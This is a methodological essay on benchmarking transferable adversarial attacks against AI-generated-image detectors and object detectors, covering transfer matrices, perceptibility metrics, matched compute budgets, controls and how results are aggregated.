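In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) published a complete matrix for a different task. They attacked seven programs that judge whether an image is AI-generated, which give each image one score and draw no boxes. They measured the programs' accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI-generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one.

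The table gives the relative drop in AUROC, in percent, with pixel changes of up to 16. R1 and R2 are versions of ResNet-50, N is a ConvNeXt and P is a ResNet-50 that looks only at small patches. C1, C2 and C3 all use the image-and-text model CLIP. The last row gives the result of an attack computed on all the programs except the target:

| Source | R1 | R2 | N | P | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
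| R1 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 90.8 | 59.4 | 7.5 | 41.4 | 9.9 |
| R2 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 65.9 | 56.5 | 2.2 | 35.2 | 7.3 |
| N | 7.7 | 3.6 | 96.9 | 34.5 | 17.0 | 26.9 | 3.4 |
| P | 7.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| C1 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 91.6 |
| C2 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 77.6 |
| C3 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 21.6 | 28.6 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| The other six | 87.0 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 54.7 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 86.5 |

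The diagonal of the matrix holds the white-box results. Attacks transferred very well among the three CLIP programs and between the two similar ResNets, but every source left at least one target almost unaffected. Transfer also depended heavily on direction. Attacks from R1 removed 90.8% of N's AUROC, while attacks from N removed only 7.7% of R1's. An average for each source would have hidden both patterns.

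The leave-one-out attack damaged every target badly, but the six sources used against C1 included its two CLIP relatives, and those used against R1 included its close relative R2. The result therefore doesn't establish that an attacker needs to know nothing about the target. Eddoubi and colleagues also tested attacks computed on all seven programs against nine new ones. With the same pixel limit, the drop was between 12.6% and 27.7% for seven of the nine, and 62.9% and 81.1% for the other two. The lowest drop in the leave-one-out row was 54.7%, so that row was a poor guide to most of the new programs.

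Leaving out a whole family of object detectors is a stricter test. To estimate how well an attack transfers to an unfamiliar transformer detector, the tester should compute the attack without DETR, DINO or any related detector. The same applies to backbones. If the tester leaves out DINO but keeps Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, the attacker still has a model that is partly related to the target.

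### Fix the images and their preparation

Every target should receive the same finished files. Nguyen and colleagues explain that published attacks are hard to compare because researchers use different datasets or subsets, and some attack every class while others attack only people. The targets should also have the same training data, so that its effect isn't confused with the effect of the detector's design.

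An attack computes its changes as decimal numbers, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. According to *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019), rounding can undo a very small perturbation. Rounding may not matter for larger ones, and Eddoubi and colleagues found that saving their images as lossless PNGs changed AUROC by at most 0.01. The simple solution is to test only the saved files. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so a tester who wants to know its effect should make it a separate condition.

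Each target should then resize and crop the files as it would in normal use. Li and colleagues found that many earlier researchers had skipped this step. Including it raised the classifiers' average accuracy under a basic attack only from 86.16% to 87.79%. The effect can be much larger for detectors. One resizing step removed most of the AFOG attack's strength against DETR.

### Measure the change instead of trusting ε

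EBAD, CAA and OSFD each apply ε differently. CAA limits only the change at each step, so ten steps of up to 2 could change a pixel by 20. Testers can avoid this confusion by measuring the difference between the original and finished images instead of relying on ε.

The largest pixel change is a poor measure of how noticeable an attack is to people. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD computed on YOLOv3 changed pixels by at most 7, the smallest maximum of any attack, while EBAD with ε set to 10 could change them by up to 10. But OSFD's average LPIPS score, where higher means a more noticeable difference, was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD.

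The maximum ignores how many pixels change and what pattern they form. A colour photograph of 500 × 375 pixels contains 562,500 values. Changing one of them by 10 gives a maximum of 10 and a total length of 10. Changing all of them by 7 gives a lower maximum but a total length of

$$7\times\sqrt{562{,}500}=5{,}250 .$$

Winter and colleagues found that total length followed LPIPS more closely than the maximum did, and suggested that it might be a better limit for attacks.

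Two details may have raised OSFD's LPIPS score of 0.19. The attack works on resized images, which Winter and colleagues returned to their original dimensions before calculating LPIPS, so the score may include some blur from resizing. Resizing a clean photograph in the same way and calculating its LPIPS would show how much of the score comes from this. LPIPS also compares features from a classification network, and OSFD is designed to distort features, so the score might overstate how visible its changes are. However, Winter and colleagues also judged from the pictures that OSFD was not the least visible attack.

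LPIPS is an estimate, and Eddoubi and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove that people can't see a perturbation. Scores also vary a lot between photographs. For CAA with ε set to 30, the average was 0.31 and the standard deviation was 0.13, so a report should give the spread as well as the average.

The fairest way to compare the attacks is to run each at several strengths and plot the damage against LPIPS. EBAD's average LPIPS was 0.11 at ε = 10 and 0.62 at ε = 50, so some setting between them should match OSFD's 0.19. Comparing EBAD at that setting with OSFD would show which attack does more damage for the same visible change.

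### Separate missed objects from wrong labels

A fall in mAP doesn't show whether the detector lost the objects or mislabelled them. Winter and colleagues propose two more scores for this:

- **AP_loc** treats all classes as one and then calculates average precision as usual. It falls when boxes disappear, move too far or appear where there is no object, and wrong labels don't affect it.
- **The classification success ratio (CSR)** is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. For each object, it uses the most confident box that overlaps the object enough.

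The mislabelling attack EBAD, computed by querying YOLOv3, lowered that detector's CSR by 51.0% but its AP_loc by only 19.5%. The detector still found most of the objects but gave many of them the wrong class.

The team describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but their formula divides by all real objects, including those the detector missed. Suppose a detector normally finds and labels 100 objects correctly. CSR is 60% if an attack hides 40 of them, and also 60% if an attack changes 40 labels but leaves every box in place. AP_loc distinguishes the two, since it falls to about 60% under the hiding attack and stays at 100% under the mislabelling attack. Testers can also divide the correctly labelled objects by the objects found, which gives 60/60 = 100% for the hiding attack and 60/100 = 60% for the mislabelling attack.

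Neither score measures how the detector performs at the confidence threshold used in the finished product. If a street camera ignores boxes with confidence below 0.5, the report should include the share of people it misses at that threshold.

### Give every attack the same resources

Researchers often compare a new attack at its best settings with an old one at its default settings. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using two attacks on image classifiers, VT and DI. Both alter the image randomly before computing each gradient and can average the gradients from several altered copies. VT with 20 copies fooled the target on 68.62% of images and DI with one copy on 65.38%, so VT, the newer attack, seemed better. When DI also used 20 copies, it fooled the target on 76.46%.

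The procedure an attack uses to take steps also matters. Li and colleagues tested NAA, which disrupts the internal features that matter most to the source model. Under a simple procedure, the target models' average accuracy was 72.65% with NAA and 91.58% without it. Under a stronger procedure that used momentum and several random changes to the image, average accuracy was 42.60% with NAA and 42.42% without it, so NAA's advantage disappeared.

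No single number of steps is fair to every attack. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum-based attacks reached their best results within ten steps and sometimes weakened after that, while other kinds of attack needed longer. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps. *BlackboxBench*, which ran 14,950 evaluations of 59 attacks, reports that some attacks, including NAA, generally need larger perturbation budgets to remain strong. A ranking made at a budget of 16 may therefore not hold at 4.

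A practical way to compare detector attacks is to give each the same computing time. OSFD takes about two and a half times as long per image as EBAD, so before concluding that OSFD is better, a tester could give EBAD two and a half times as many steps and check whether it improves.

### Add controls

Random noise with the same pixel limit as the attack shows how much of the damage does not depend on the attacker's calculations. Eddoubi and colleagues found that noise lowered AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9%, depending on the limit, while their leave-one-out attack lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8%. But they measured these noise levels on the original seven programs, so it is hard to say how much of the 12.6% drop in one of the newer programs was due to the attack. A test therefore needs to measure the effect of noise on each target separately.

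For a patch, a grey square, a random pattern or the same patch turned upside down serves this purpose.

A clean result for each target is just as necessary, especially for defended models. Zhao and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier that mislabelled 22.2% of the images before any attack. Under a projected gradient descent attack computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, it mislabelled 22.1% of the same images. The attack had achieved nothing, but without the clean result, 22.1% could be mistaken for a modest success. An attack computed on a robust source raised the share to 62.0%.

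### Report every cell before averaging

If a paper reports only an average, readers can't recover the individual results. Publishing every cell of the matrix lets them calculate any average themselves and find mistakes, such as the identical rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues.

The mean, the median and the worst case are useful for different purposes. In the matrix of programs that recognise AI-generated images, attacks from C1 lowered the AUROC of the six other programs by 3.6%, 4.3%, 27.8%, 46.3%, 91.6% and 95.4%. The mean drop is 44.8% and the median is 37.1%, but only N, at 46.3%, had a drop close to the mean. The mean is useful if the next target is likely to resemble a random choice from the set. The median is less sensitive to one extreme result, but it can be small even when a minority of targets are badly affected.

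Someone defending a detector should look at the largest drop that any source caused. This figure can only rise as the tester adds sources, so a comparison between detectors is fair only if each was tested against the same number and variety of sources. Li and colleagues report the average, best and worst results over all sources for each attack, which helps show whether a good average depends on one lucky choice of source.

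#### Why related detectors count for less

An average also depends on how many related models the tester included for each model. In the same matrix, R1 looks like a better source than C1, with an average drop of 51.4% on the other programs compared with C1's 44.8%. If the team had added two more CLIP programs with typical results for that group, C1's average would have risen to 57.0% and R1's would have fallen to 43.4%, reversing their order without any change to either attack.

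For the same reason, ten related detectors provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. If n results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

If the results of n detectors have a correlation of ρ with one another, they count as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent results. Ten of the 48 detectors in the driving simulator were versions of Faster R-CNN. If the correlation between their results were 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, they would count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent detectors. Using more photographs would not raise this number, because it reduces only the uncertainty from the choice of photographs.

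One remedy is to average within each family first and then across families. The tester still has to decide what counts as a family, and DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone could reasonably be grouped with DINO or with Faster R-CNN. If the conclusion depends on that decision, the report should give the results for both groupings.

### What it costs

Computing OSFD on the full VOC 2007 test set would take about 61 hours per source detector, so computing it on all nine detectors in the hypothetical grid would take about 545 hours, or nearly 23 days, on one graphics card. Testing every set of images on every detector would add less than 16 hours, even at 0.14 seconds per image. Adversarial training would take additional time.

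Testers with less computing time should reduce the number of photographs first. With 500 photographs, OSFD takes about six hours per source. The margin of error for a success rate near 50% grows from about 1.4 to 4.4 percentage points, which is still small compared with most differences between detectors. Testers should use the same 500 photographs for every detector and include enough examples of every class, because rare classes count as much as common ones in mAP. To estimate the margin of error for mAP, they can repeatedly draw 500 photographs at random from those 500, with repeats allowed, and recalculate mAP each time.

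A small test could use six targets:

| Target | Training | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | A convolutional head |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | The effect of robustness on that design |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | A transformer head on the same backbone |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | Whether training helps both heads equally |
| DINO, Swin-L | Ordinary | A large transformer backbone |
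| YOLO26 | Ordinary | A recent real-time detector |

Three sources would be enough to start with: an ordinary Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, an adversarially trained copy of it, and Mask R-CNN with Swin-T. None of them is also a target. Comparing the two versions of Faster R-CNN would show whether a robust source changes the result, and Mask R-CNN adds a source whose backbone is related to DINO's. Winter and colleagues have already run OSFD on both designs, so the code should need little adaptation. If there is time, YOLOv3 could be a fourth source.

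Each target would have six tests: clean images, random noise, the three transferred attacks, and a direct attack with full access to its weights. The direct attack has to suit the detector. For DINO, it could be the attention attack by Jayasundara and colleagues. Running OSFD on the three sources would take about 18 hours, and running all 36 tests would take less than an hour. Direct attacks with about ten gradient steps should add little time.

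Training the three adversarially trained detectors will probably take more compute than running all the attacks. Training public weights further on a fixed set of attacked images, as Winter and colleagues did, takes less compute but may protect the detector mainly against those attacks. If the tester doesn't have enough compute for any adversarial training, the other four targets still allow a useful comparison of ordinary detectors, and the claim should be limited to ordinary detectors.
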